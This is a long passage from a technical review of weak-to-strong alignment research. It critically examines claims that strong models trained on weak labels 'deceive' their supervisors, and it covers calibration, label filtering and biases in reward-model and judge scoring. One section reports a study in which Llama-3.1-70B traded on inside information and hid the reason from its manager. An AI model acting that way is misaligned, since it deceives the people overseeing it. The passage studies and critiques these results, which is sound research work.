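This counts as deception because Mistral-7B identifies the safer answer as better and GPT-2 doesn't. But the 0.99 confidence comes from the separate copy of Mistral-7B. The student trained on GPT-2's labels was almost undecided about this pair before the helpfulness data was added, so it had little knowledge to conceal.

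Most of the damage came from the weak labels. Replacing the dataset's labels with GPT-2's lowered the reward difference by 4.5 in log-odds, and adding the helpfulness data lowered it by another 1.0. The second drop is what one would expect from helpfulness data, since a list of methods answers the question more directly than advice about assistance programmes.

### Weak labels leave the student close to undecided

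The same process could explain most of the flips. A student learns from its supervisor's labels, so it tends to be unsure about the same kinds of cases as its supervisor. If a competing goal then shifts all the student's preferences by a similar amount, the ones that were nearly even flip first.

Suppose the shift lowers the log-odds of the student choosing the correct answer by 0.4. On a pair that the supervisor can judge reliably, the student's confidence in the correct answer falls from 0.80 to 0.73, and it still gets the pair right. On a pair that the supervisor can't judge reliably, the student's confidence falls from 0.55 to 0.45, and it gets the pair wrong. The flips are concentrated on pairs the supervisor can't judge reliably, even though the student has no information about which pairs those are.

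Yang and colleagues instead hypothesise that the student can roughly infer the limits of the supervisor's knowledge from its choices alone. In reward modelling, the student trains on the supervisor's probabilities, which could reveal where the supervisor is unsure. They found the same pattern in preference training, where the student sees only which answer the supervisor chose. Close calls explain this without the student inferring those limits. When a supervisor is unsure about a type of question, its choices are often wrong and partly cancel out, so the student ends up unsure too, with or without the probabilities.

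A direct test would compare flip rates among pairs on which the harmlessness-only student was equally confident. If pairs that only the strong model knows still flipped more often, close calls couldn't fully explain the difference. The paper instead plots flips against the confidence of the two copies trained on the dataset's labels, which can't settle the question.

A later study suggests that mixing the two goals weakens preferences even when there is no weak supervisor to deceive. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 GPT-2 and SmolLM2 reward models on HH-RLHF's own labels for helpfulness, harmlessness or both. Even when a model trained on both goals picked the right answer, its scores were closer to zero than those of models trained on one goal. Of the harmlessness test items that at least one single-goal model got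 right, the mixed model got 62% right on average. This measure is harsh, because when two models disagree about a pair, one of them has to be right. But it shows that models trained on both goals often get pairs wrong that a single-goal model gets right.

Tanwar and Atanasova traced part of the interference to shared neurons. Nearly half of the neurons they associated with either goal were associated with both. Copying the activity of these shared neurons into a mixed model shifted its preferences one way when the activity came from a helpfulness-only model, and the other way when it came from a harmlessness-only model. So the two goals compete for the same parts of the network, at least in these small models.

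How much helpfulness and harmlessness conflict also depends on the training method. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) represents each goal as a direction of change in the model's weights and adds the two directions. The directions were moderately similar, and the trade-off between the goals was small. A developer might therefore avoid some of the flips by combining the goals differently, though the study did not use a weak supervisor.

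### The explicit condition favours the result

The reward for harmful predictions makes flips likelier exactly where the weak model's confidence is below 0.75. Let *p* be the supervisor's confidence in the safer answer for a training pair, and α the weight of the harmful reward. While the student prefers the harmful answer, its loss on the pair is

$$\text{CE}(M, p) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(M, 0)$$

where CE is the cross-entropy. The loss is lowest when

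$$M = \frac{p}{1+\alpha}$$

Yang and colleagues set α to 0.5, so training pulls the student towards a target of *p*/1.5, where *p* is the supervisor's confidence. The target is above 0.5 only if *p* is above 0.75. Suppose the student is wrong and the weak label is right. A confidence of 0.9 gives a target of 0.6, and the student corrects its mistake. With a confidence of 0.6, the target is only 0.4, so the student stays wrong.

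The threshold for recovery is thus the same as the main threshold for knowing a pair. The harmful reward can trap the student only on training pairs that the supervisor doesn't know. If the student treats similar test pairs the same way, many flips will occur on pairs the supervisor doesn't know because of how the loss is built.

Preference training has a similar bias. A correct weak label opposes the harmful reward and has twice its weight, but when the label is wrong, both push the student towards the harmful answer. Wrong labels occur only on pairs that the supervisor lacks the knowledge to judge, so the harmful reward does the most damage on those pairs.

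The implicit condition doesn't have this problem because its helpfulness pairs don't depend on what the weak model got right, so it is the better evidence.

### A larger region collects more flips

A stronger model can correctly rank more of the pairs that the same supervisor cannot, so the deception score would rise even if flips happened at random.

Yang and colleagues raise this objection themselves. Using the largest GPT-2 as the supervisor, they found that the deception score grew faster than the region's share of all test pairs, particularly in the explicit condition. They conclude that the region's size contributes only a little, and that the main cause is probably that stronger models are more prone to deceive.

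The comparison suggests that flips aren't spread evenly over all test pairs, but neither are the pairs that could flip, which are the ones the student would otherwise get right. In the invented example above, the region contains 35% of all pairs, 40% of the pairs that could flip and 50% of the flips. Yet the student was slightly less likely to flip a pair there (17%) than a pair that neither model knew (18%). Flips were more common where the supervisor was uncertain, and what the strong model knew made almost no difference.

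A fairer comparison would use the flip rate in each region, as in the last column of that table. If the rate rose with the student's ability only on pairs that the strong model alone knew, the region's size couldn't explain the rise, but close calls or the design of the harmful reward still might. The score exceeded the region's share by the most in the explicit condition, where the loss itself favours this outcome.

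### Spontaneous deception or copied mistakes?

Yang and colleagues also looked for deception without a competing goal. They counted the pairs that the strong copy trained on the dataset's labels got right and the harmlessness-only student got wrong. The share of these pairs in the region that only the strong model knows was again above zero and rose with the gap in ability, though it was lower than in the implicit condition.

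They are more cautious about this result. When the student is stronger, more of the supervisor's wrong labels may fall on pairs the student could have known, and they say they can't distinguish this from active deception.

The caution is justified, because a student that imitated its supervisor perfectly would also get a positive score. Suppose the strong copy is right on 500 pairs that the supervisor gets wrong, and is at least 75% confident on 300 of them. The student would get all 500 wrong and score 300/500, or 0.6. With a stronger model, the strong copy would be confident on more of these pairs, so the score would rise even though the student still only reproduced the supervisor's labels.

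The main experiments avoid this problem because both students learn from the same weak labels. But those labels also determine which pairs are close calls for the student, so they can still influence which pairs flip.

### Filtering out uncertain labels did not help

If the student learns the limits of its supervisor's knowledge from the supervisor's mistakes, removing those mistakes should reduce deception. Yang and colleagues tested this with SimPO in the implicit condition. They kept only the pairs that the weak model got right with a confidence of at least 0.75, and reduced the helpfulness data to the same number of pairs. The deception scores did not fall consistently.

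They suggest that a strong model might still infer its supervisor's weaknesses from the kinds of examples that remain. More likely, the filter removed the training the student needed. A student that learns harmlessness only from cases that are easy for the weak model won't necessarily become confident on harder ones, so the competing goal of helpfulness can still change its answers on those.

A confidence filter can change the difficulty and topic mix of the training data. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had the weak model answer each math question ten times and kept the questions on which its answers mostly agreed. As they tightened the filter, the average difficulty of the remaining questions fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale, and the share of probability and counting questions fell from 10.8% to 4.3%.

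Some filtering still improved the students' accuracy, but too much reduced it. Shi and colleagues then had the partly trained student answer the discarded questions and added its most consistent answers to the training data. With an 8-billion-parameter supervisor, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 student scored 75.2% on school mathematics without filtering, 80.3% with filtering, and 81.5% when its answers to the discarded questions were also added. They did not test harmlessness, where the student's most consistent answers could be harmful.

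Yang and colleagues also tried a gentler version of the filter on reward models in the implicit condition, multiplying each weak label's loss by |2*M* − 1|, where *M* is the supervisor's confidence. This had only a limited effect on the deception score, though Afzali and colleagues later got better chat models with the same weight. The weighting reduces the influence of uncertain labels but gives the student no information about which answer is right.

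The weight uses only the weak model's confidence, whereas the strict filter uses the true labels to check that the weak model was right. Human overseers of a more capable system wouldn't have those labels, so they couldn't have used the strict filter even if it had worked.

### Training through an intermediate model helped somewhat

The other countermeasure narrows the gap in ability by training in stages. Yang and colleagues used Mistral-7B as the final student and tried every available model between it and the weak supervisor as an intermediate:

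1. Train the weak model on the first 4,000 pairs with the dataset's labels.
2. Have it label the next 4,000 pairs, and train the intermediate model on those labels.
3. Have the intermediate model relabel the first 4,000 pairs.
4. Train Mistral-7B on the new labels together with the helpfulness data.

The competing goal is present only in the last step. Adding an intermediate model made Mistral-7B more accurate on harmlessness and consistently lowered its deception score, but many of the flips were still on pairs that only the strong model could judge correctly. Burns and colleagues found no such benefit for reward models, though they trained on different data and measured only accuracy.

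Yang and colleagues suggest that the intermediate model has knowledge of some cases that the weak model lacks, so there are fewer where the student can deceive. The improvement in accuracy points to a simpler explanation. If the intermediate model's labels are better, the student should have fewer borderline judgments that the helpfulness data can reverse.

The method needs a series of models between the supervisor and the final student. The intermediate models also learn from the weak model's labels, so they can pass on its mistakes as well as correct them.

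### Is "deception" the right word?

Later papers have mostly cited or reinterpreted the finding. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* treats weak-to-strong deception as an established phenomenon, while Shi and colleagues cite it as a case of overfitting to wrong labels. The closest follow-up, *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026), uses a different measure and no competing goal, so it doesn't repeat the experiment.

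Overfitting is the more modest interpretation. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that studies of humanlike failures in AI often claim more than their evidence supports. They distinguish between evidence of what a model does, how its behavior affects other people or systems, and why it behaves that way. A claim about intent needs the last kind of evidence, which requires experiments that intervene on a proposed cause and rule out other explanations.

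By that standard, Yang and colleagues have evidence only of behaviour. Varying the competing goal showed that it can cause flips, but not that the student chose where to make them. Gupta and colleagues suggest defining deception as producing outputs that systematically make an evaluator less accurate. The deception score doesn't meet even this definition, which doesn't require intent, because the weak model never evaluates the student after training and so can't be misled.

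Another ICLR 2025 paper argued that RLHF can unintentionally teach models to mislead people, but its evidence has also been challenged. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found major bugs in that paper's code. After correcting them for one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim.

Researchers can measure deception more directly by examining what a model writes and does. In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put models in charge of a simulated investment portfolio and gave them inside information about a merger. They recorded whether the models traded on it, hid the reason for the trade in a report to their manager, and kept hiding it when questioned. In one case, Llama-3.1-70B reasoned privately that it needed a deceptive reply, then told the manager that its algorithms had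 spotted a market trend. This behavior is much closer to the ordinary meaning of deception than a shift in preference from 0.53 to 0.30.

Weak supervision reduced deception in this experiment. The larger model wrote answers to general honesty prompts, and a smaller honesty-trained model supplied its own probabilities for every next token. Training then moved the larger model's probabilities towards the smaller model's. In the highest-pressure scenario, with instructions to act ethically, teams of models kept up a deception in 3% of runs, down from 80%. The larger models had already been trained on honest example answers, so the drop can't all be attributed to the small supervisor. The training also had no competing goal, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models would stay honest if it had one.

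## Confident errors where the supervisor is unsure

A supervisor is least likely to catch a strong model's mistake when the strong model is confident and the supervisor is unsure. Osooli and colleagues measured how often this happens when a strong model is trained on weak labels for harmlessness alone. Such cases made up between 0.2% and 46% of the strong model's errors, depending on the training method and dataset. The share was highest when the strong model's confidence scores varied widely, and they propose this spread as a warning sign. But most of the link follows from how they defined the measure, and the weak labels in their experiment seem to have been no more accurate than chance.

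### Four pipelines and one measure

Osooli and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model as the weak supervisor and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model as the student, both already trained for chat. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and 15,000 from PKU-SafeRLHF, and split each set into thirds. They used the first third to train the weak model on the dataset's own labels, the second for weak labelling, and the last for testing. To get the weak labels, they prompted the weak model to pick the better answer in each pair.

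The weak model was trained with either SFT or RLHF, and the student with either SFT or RLAIF. This gives four pipelines, each run on both datasets, for eight settings.

Osooli and colleagues calculated a model's confidence in the safer answer as Yang and colleagues had done with SimPO, by comparing the average log-probability per token of the two answers. The student makes an error when its confidence, *C_s*, is below 0.5. Blind-spot deception is the share of these errors on which the student is confident and the weak model, with confidence *C_w*, is undecided:

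$$d_{\text{BS}} = \frac{\#\{C_s < 0.5-\tau \ \text{ and } \ |C_w - 0.5| < \tau\}}{\#\{C_s < 0.5\}}$$

With τ at 0.25, the main setting, an error counts if the student's confidence is below 0.25 and the weak model's is between 0.25 and 0.75. Suppose the student gives the safer answer a confidence of 0.15. The error counts if the weak model's confidence in that answer is 0.55, but not if it is 0.10, because the student may then have copied a confident mistake.

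Osooli and colleagues say that the measure, despite its name, doesn't prove strategic intent. Its practical advantage over Yang and colleagues' deception score is that it doesn't require a second copy of the strong model trained on the true labels.

### A bound on the student's error

Osooli and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the student's risk, its average squared distance from the true reward. The limit has two parts, the supervisor's own risk and the misfit *M*, which is the average squared difference between the student's scores and the supervisor's:

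$$R_{\text{student}} \le \left(\sqrt{R_{\text{weak}}} + \sqrt{M}\right)^2$$

This is the triangle inequality: the student can't be further from the truth than its distance from the supervisor plus the supervisor's distance from the truth. The misfit can be split up further:

$$M = (\bar r_s - \bar r_w)^2 + \text{Var}(r_s) + \text{Var}(r_w) - 2\,\text{Cov}(r_s, r_w)$$

The first term is the squared difference between the two models' average scores. The variances measure how much each model's scores vary, and the covariance measures how far they rise and fall together. When both models used SFT on PKU-SafeRLHF, the supervisor's risk was 0.030 and the misfit 0.003, so the bound is (0.174 + 0.055)², or about 0.053.

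The bound can't be lower than the supervisor's own risk, so it can't predict when a student will outperform its supervisor. Also, because nobody has the true reward, Osooli and colleagues used the weak model's confidence in the human-preferred answer in its place, so the reported values don't measure distance from the true reward.

### Results in eight settings

| Dataset | Weak model, then student | Variance of student's confidence | Risk bound | Blind-spot deception |
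|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | SFT, SFT | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.002 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | SFT, RLAIF | 0.016 | 0.056 | 0.019 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | RLHF, SFT | 0.014 | 0.075 | 0.006 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | RLHF, RLAIF | 0.088 | 0.194 | 0.457 |
| HH-RLHF | SFT, SFT | 0.025 | 0.086 | 0.023 |
| HH-RLHF | SFT, RLAIF | 0.041 | 0.174 | 0.162 |
| HH-RLHF | RLHF, SFT | 0.025 | 0.249 | 0.040 |
| HH-RLHF | RLHF, RLAIF | 0.050 | 0.170 | 0.073 |

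The number of confident errors in a blind spot ranged from about five of the 5,000 test pairs in the best setting to about 1,070 in the worst. RLAIF students did worse than SFT students in every comparison with the same dataset and weak model.

Osooli and colleagues ranked the eight settings by each quantity and compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means that two rankings are identical. The student's variance had a correlation of 0.929 with blind-spot deception, or 0.893 without the extreme setting. The risk bound had a correlation of 0.833, but this result is not fully independent of the first because the bound includes the student's variance. The covariance between the two models had a correlation of only 0.595, which could easily be due to chance.

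The paper calls these results exploratory, since they rest on eight settings, one model family and two harmlessness datasets. It also doesn't test whether reducing the variance would reduce the errors.

### Much of the correlation is built in

If a student's scores stay close to 0.5, few of them can fall below 0.25, however bad the student's judgment is. If the average score is 0.5 and the variance is 0.014, at most 18% of scores can be 0.25 or lower, whatever the shape of the distribution. With a variance of 0.088, the limit is 58%.

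This argument holds only if the variance measures the spread of scores across pairs. The paper's appendix instead describes it as variation over three repeated rounds of labelling. But the appendix also lists the standard deviation of each student's confidence across the test pairs, and these figures match the square roots of the variances to within 0.007 if the four rows for each dataset are read in reverse order. The rows were probably mislabelled, and the variances and standard deviations almost certainly measure the same spread across pairs.

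The students' average confidence was between 0.475 and 0.521, so 0.5 is a reasonable assumption. If the scores also follow a bell curve, the variance alone predicts how many errors should be confident. The table compares this prediction with the paper's broader measure, which counts every confident error except those where the weak model was confidently right:

| Dataset | Weak model, then student | Confident share of errors, predicted | Broader measure, reported |
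|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | SFT, SFT | 3% | 2.7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | SFT, RLAIF | 5% | 4.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | RLHF, SFT | 3% | 2.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | RLHF, RLAIF | 40% | 48.6% |
| HH-RLHF | SFT, SFT | 12% | 13.8% |
| HH-RLHF | SFT, RLAIF | 21% | 23.8% |
| HH-RLHF | RLHF, SFT | 11% | 13.2% |
| HH-RLHF | RLHF, RLAIF | 26% | 30.0% |

The prediction uses no information about the weak model and still comes close in every setting. The rank correlation between the variance and the broader measure is exactly 1.

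A developer can calculate the variance without human labels, but can't use it to distinguish a student that makes confident errors from a good one. Suppose a student always gives the safer answer a confidence of 0.9, and the two answers come in random order. Its scores for the first answer are 0.9 half the time and 0.1 the other half. The variance is 0.16, nearly twice the highest value in the table, even though the student makes no errors.

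### Copied errors and new ones

The variance doesn't fully explain blind-spot deception. On HH-RLHF, the RLAIF student with an RLHF-trained supervisor had the larger variance, but the one with an SFT-trained supervisor had more than twice as much blind-spot deception. Osooli and colleagues conclude that the weak model's training changes where the blind spots are.

The figures allow a more specific explanation. The RLHF-trained weak model's confidence varied almost twice as much on this dataset, so fewer of its scores fell near the middle of the range. By the same bell-curve estimate, about 74% of pairs scored between 0.25 and 0.75, compared with 87% for the SFT-trained weak model. The scores of the student it supervised also followed its own closely, with a correlation of 0.89, against 0.52 for the student with the SFT-trained supervisor. As a result, the first student's confident errors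 were mostly ones that its supervisor also made confidently. These shared errors made up 22.7% of all its errors, and blind-spot errors made up 7.3%. For the second student, the figures were 7.6% and 16.2%.

The measure is useful mainly because it separates these two kinds of error, which need different remedies. A better supervisor would fix the mistakes the student copied, but mistakes in a blind spot come from something the student added.

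However, "blind spot" doesn't describe the PKU-SafeRLHF results well, because the weak model's scores varied so little that about 95% of pairs counted as undecided. Changing τ doesn't fix this, because raising it requires more confidence from the student but also makes it easier for the weak model to count as undecided.

### Were the weak labels any good?

The students were wrong on 47% to 56% of the test pairs, so by this measure they did about as well as guessing.

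The reported covariances suggest that their labels were to blame. The weak model has one confidence score when a pair is ordered by the human label and another when it is ordered by the weak label. If the labels agree, the two scores are the same. If they disagree, one score is 1 minus the other. With an average score of 0.5 and a share *a* of labels that agree,

$$\text{Cov} = (2a - 1)\,\text{Var}$$

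This assumes that agreement doesn't depend on how confident the weak model is. For the SFT-trained weak model on PKU-SafeRLHF, the covariance was 0.00007 and the variance 0.015, so *a* is about 50%. For the other weak models, *a* is between 49% and 52%. Replacing each confidence score with right or wrong gives almost the same result.

That is surprisingly bad for a 3-billion-parameter model, since Afzali and colleagues got 69% agreement on harmlessness from OPT-125M. Fine-tuning may have caused this by making the weak model worse at following the comparison prompt. For example, if it mostly picked whichever answer came first, its labels would match the human ones about half the time.

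The confidence score is flawed because it compares how likely a model is to write each answer, not which answer the model would judge to be better. SFT trains a model only on the preferred answers, so nothing teaches it to make the rejected ones less likely. The weak model also chose its labels by answering a prompt, so a likelihood score near 0.5 is poor evidence that it was undecided when it labelled the pair.

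The experiment is therefore poor evidence about what students do with useful but imperfect labels. It does show that a student can develop strong preferences after training on labels that contain almost no information.

### Do students inherit their supervisor's calibration?

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. When it is 80% confident, it should be right 80% of the time. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between the two:

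$$\text{ECE} = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\,M - P(\text{correct}\mid M)\,\big|$$

The student with the largest score variance in Osooli and colleagues' experiment was badly calibrated. A well-calibrated model with that variance would be right much more often than wrong when it was confident, so its average confidence in the human-preferred answer would be 0.5 plus twice the variance, or 0.68. None of the eight students averaged more than 0.521.

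*Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on calibration because its models learned to compare answers. The experiments used CAI-Harmless, the dataset from Yang and colleagues' deception experiments, with 4,000 pairs each for training the supervisors, weak labelling and testing. The models were the four sizes of GPT-2 and four Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters.

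They first proved that a student's calibration error can't be far from its supervisor's if the two make similar predictions. For a choice between two answers, the result is

$$\big|\text{ECE}_{\text{student}} - \text{ECE}_{\text{weak}}\big| \le \sqrt{1 - e^{-d}}$$

where *d* is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of predictions differ. The bound is loose. If the student is 90% confident whenever its supervisor is 80% confident, *d* is 0.044 and the bound allows a difference of 0.21. The actual difference can't be more than 0.1.

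In the experiments, students only partly inherited their supervisor's calibration. After one pass through the data, larger students tended to be less well calibrated than smaller ones. As the supervisor's size increased, the students' calibration error first fell and then rose. Yao and colleagues suggest a trade-off in which a larger supervisor may be less well calibrated but disagrees less with the student.

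Longer training made the students imitate their supervisors more closely. With the smallest Pythia and GPT-2 models as supervisors, which had low calibration errors of 0.049 and 0.042, this improved the students' calibration but lowered their accuracy. The largest GPT-2 student even became less accurate than its supervisor, which was right on 91% of pairs. Because these supervisors were well calibrated, the test doesn't show how readily a student picks up bad calibration from its supervisor, though the bound implies that a perfect imitator would.

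CAI-Harmless also seems much easier than HH-RLHF, because the 70-million-parameter Pythia got 92% of the CAI-Harmless pairs right. Such a dataset can't have many blind spots, and they would barely affect an average over all pairs. If a student were overconfident by 0.4 on 5% of pairs and perfectly calibrated on the rest, its ECE would be at most 0.02.

### When disagreement and confidence help

In Osooli and colleagues' bound, a student that departs from its supervisor has a worse guarantee. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, proved a result in which the misfit has the opposite sign:

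$$\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{student}}] \le \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{weak}}] - \mathbb{E}[M] + \varepsilon$$

Here disagreement is an improvement, as long as the remainder ε is small. ε vanishes when the student's predictions match the average of all the supervisors that could have produced that student. Supervisors trained on different samples of data make different random mistakes, which tend to cancel in the average. A student that matches this average therefore keeps only the mistakes that all the supervisors share. Xu and colleagues proved that a large enough student does match it in a simplified regression problem.

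The two results are compatible because the first describes the worst case and the second depends on ε. But averaging can't remove a blind spot that the supervisors share.

Xu and colleagues' theory also suggests that more decisive student predictions favour weak-to-strong generalization, which is hard to reconcile with treating widely spread confidence as a warning sign. Decisiveness presumably helps when the student has averaged out its supervisor's mistakes and hurts when it has learned noise, so a developer would still need some true labels to tell which had happened.

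The choice of loss affects what a student learns from an undecided supervisor. If the supervisor gives an answer a probability of 0.5, ordinary cross-entropy is lowest when the student also says 0.5, so training makes the student undecided too. Reverse cross-entropy swaps the two predictions:

$$\text{RCE} = -\,s\log w - (1-s)\log(1-w)$$

Here *s* is the student's probability and *w* is the supervisor's. When *w* is 0.5, the loss is log 2 whatever the student predicts, so the label has no effect. When *w* is 0.7, the loss is lowest at *s* = 1, so training pushes the student towards certainty. Xu and colleagues found that combining the two losses consistently improved their students.

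### Training on the labels the supervisor is sure of

Another way to handle uncertain labels is to leave them out. Afzali and colleagues sorted the weakly labelled pairs in HH-RLHF by the labeller's confidence and trained students on only the top 30% or 40%. They compared this with their weighting method, which keeps every pair but makes near-ties count for almost nothing. The figures show how often the trained model's answer got a higher gold reward than the answer it gave after SFT alone:

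| Student and data | Human labels, full dataset | Top 30% | Top 40% | All pairs, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, harmlessness | 69.2% | 72.3% | 70.5% | 72.9% |
| OPT-1.3B, helpfulness | 70.2% | 70.1% | 66.3% | 72.7% |
| OPT-1.3B, both | 71.9% | 67.7% | 68.2% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harmlessness | 65.7% | 70.6% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, helpfulness | 58.5% | 58.7% | 60.2% | 70.8% |
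| Qwen2.5-7B, both | 72.7% | 71.3% | 70.4% | 75.2% |

According to the paper's abstract, a confident subset works substantially better than full human labelling, but in these figures that is true only for harmlessness. The top 30% did about as well as human labels on helpfulness and worse on the combined data. The human and weak columns also have different baselines, because the labels determine which answers a student learns from during SFT.

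Weighting beat filtering in all six rows. The filter's best cut-off also differed between datasets, and a developer wouldn't know it in advance. When Afzali and colleagues gave near-ties half weight instead of almost none, the Qwen student's average fell from 72.7% to 69.4%.

So uncertain labels do some harm, and a student can manage with fewer of them. But Afzali and colleagues measured only overall performance, so a student that improved on average could still have become confidently wrong where the labeller's judgment is unreliable.

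## How helpfulness and harmlessness were scored

Most results on weakly supervised chat models depend on scores from a reward model or a judge model. Both kinds of scorer have known biases, and several experiments had no strong ceiling for comparison.

### Which studies reported a ceiling

| Study | Weak supervisor | Strong model | What the weak model supplied | Scored by | Strong ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
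| Burns and colleagues | Smaller GPT-4-family models | Larger GPT-4-family models | Preference labels | Accuracy on human comparisons | Yes |
| Tao and Li | OPT-125M | Seven models, 1.3B to 13B | Preference labels | Gold reward models, GPT-4 | Yes |
| Afzali and colleagues | OPT-125M, Qwen2.5-0.5B | OPT and Qwen2.5 models, up to 14B | Preference labels with confidence weights | Gold reward model | Yes |
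| Ji and colleagues | Correctors of 2B, 7B and 13B | 11 chat models; trained students up to 70B | Corrected answers | GPT-4, with human checks | Only for a 7B student |
| *Stream Aligner* | 2B corrector | Llama2-70B-Chat | Corrected sentences | GPT-4 | No |
| Lyu and colleagues | Three models, 7B to 8B | Llama2-70B | Whole answers | 6.9B reward model, GPT-4o, people | No |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-2 and other small models | Models up to Llama 3 70B | Preference labels | Accuracy on labelled pairs | Yes |
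| Osooli and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Preference labels | Answer likelihoods on human-labelled pairs | No |

Calculating the performance gap recovered (PGR) requires scores for the supervisor, the student and the ceiling on the same scale. Burns and colleagues reported PGR directly. Yang and colleagues plotted all three accuracies for their reward models, so readers can calculate PGR for those too.

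Tao and Li don't report a score for OPT-125M's own answers, so the PGR can't be calculated exactly. OPT-1.3B scored 4.84 with weak labels and 4.63 with human labels. If OPT-125M scored 2, the PGR would be 1.08, and if it scored 4, the PGR would be 1.33.

PGR would be a strange measure here anyway, because OPT-125M only supplied labels and the student saw none of its writing. It makes more sense to compare how much each set of labels improved the student. Weak labels added 2.61 points and human labels added 2.41, so weak labels produced 108% of the gain from human labels. But the weak labels that always contradicted the human labels still added 1.79 points, or 74% of that gain, so this ratio clearly doesn't measure only label quality.

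Afzali and colleagues measured how often each model beat its own earlier version. They had a ceiling, but a weak supervisor's rate can't serve as the floor for a different model because the two rates are measured against different baselines.

The other studies lack a ceiling for the strong models that matter most. A gain over the untrained model shows that weak supervision helped, but not how much more improvement was possible. For example, Lyu and colleagues raised a 70B model's average score from 49 to 68. That is nearly all of the possible gain if fine-tuning the same model on the human-preferred answers would have given 70, but less than half if it would have given 90.

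### Reward models can reward the wrong thing

A reward model learns which features of an answer predict winning a comparison, and some of those features have little to do with quality. Suppose longer answers won more often in its training data, and it learned to add 0.01 points per word regardless of content. A student that pads an answer with 50 empty words then gains half a point. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this gives the padded answer a 62% predicted chance of beating the unpadded one.

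Weak supervision could make this worse. A model with 125 million parameters may be poor at assessing arguments, so it might score answers partly by length. Its student would then write longer answers, and a scorer with the same bias would rate them higher. There is no direct evidence that this happened in any of these experiments, but comparing the lengths of the students' answers would be an easy way to check.

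Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens when a chat model optimizes against an imperfect reward model. They used a large reward model as the source of truth, trained smaller ones on its labels, and then selected or trained answers to please the smaller ones. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the true score rose and then fell. When the chat model simply picked the best of several answers, the true gain followed

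$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where *d* is the distance from the original model (the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and α and β are constants fitted to the data. With α at 1 and β at 0.1, the true gain peaks at a distance of 5 and is back to zero at 10.

Most weakly supervised students did not train against the model that later scored them, which avoids the most direct version of this problem, but the training labels and the scorer can still share biases. Using several scorers helps only if their biases differ. Tao and Li used three for chat, but two were built on Mistral-7B, which was also one of their students. Their main scorer was smaller than their largest student, OPT-13B.

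They chose all three scorers from the leaderboard of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) later wrote a harder version, *RewardBench 2*, with new prompts. For most of these prompts, the reward model has to find the one good answer among four. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the original.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) separates style from content, and its results are more worrying for this purpose. Its hardest comparisons pair a correct answer in a plain style with an incorrect one that is longer or more heavily formatted. Even leading reward models got only 46.6% of these right, slightly worse than guessing. A gain of a few tenths of a point in gold reward could easily come from a change in style.

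The scorer in Lyu and colleagues' experiment had 6.9 billion parameters, about as many as the weak teachers and a tenth as many as the 70B student. If the student made a mistake too subtle for its teachers, the scorer might well miss it too.

They also put each reward through a sigmoid, which maps it to a number between 0 and 100, before averaging. This makes the average depend on the reward model's zero point, which Bradley–Terry training doesn't determine. Suppose one student's two answers get rewards of 0 and 0, and another's get −3 and 3. Both students average 50. Adding 2 to every reward changes none of the differences between answers, but the first student now averages 88 and the second 63. The large gains in that study probably don't depend on the zero point, but small ones might.

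### Length, order and style sway judge models

Judge models are known to favor long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked the same GPT-4 model to be concise or verbose, and its win rate on AlpacaEval ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on the instruction. Adjusting for length narrowed the range to 41.9% to 51.6%. The AlpacaEval results for Aligner and weak-to-strong search include this adjustment, but the net win rates for Aligner on BeaverTails and HarmfulQA don't.

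The prompts also differ in how much they encourage length. Ji and colleagues told GPT-4 to watch for verbose and redundant answers. Lyu and colleagues told GPT-4o to consider depth and level of detail, and Tao and Li used nearly the same wording. In one of Lyu and colleagues' examples, a user asks whether Bali is an interesting place to visit. Their student's answer has about 115 words, and none of the answers from the six other methods has more than 50. The long answer is more informative, but a judge asked to reward detail would be unlikely to choose a shorter one.

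The two studies' prompts define helpfulness differently. Ji and colleagues told the judge to ignore safety when scoring it, while Lyu and colleagues' helpfulness prompt called for a single score that also covers harmlessness. A polite refusal to explain how to make a bomb should lose on helpfulness in the first study but could win in the second, so the two sets of results aren't comparable.

The order of the answers also biases judges. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, found that this bias varies by judge and by task, and depends strongly on the difference in quality between the answers. It therefore distorts close comparisons most, such as those between a student trained on weak labels and one trained on human labels.

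To control for position bias, Lyu and colleagues ran every comparison twice, with the answers swapped, and recorded a tie if GPT-4o chose whichever answer was shown first both times. Tao and Li's prompt includes an instruction not to let the order influence the judgment, but that doesn't guarantee GPT-4 will follow it. Ji and colleagues don't mention swapping the answers when they describe their evaluation. If the corrected answer always came second, any bias towards one position would have shifted all their net win rates in the same direction.

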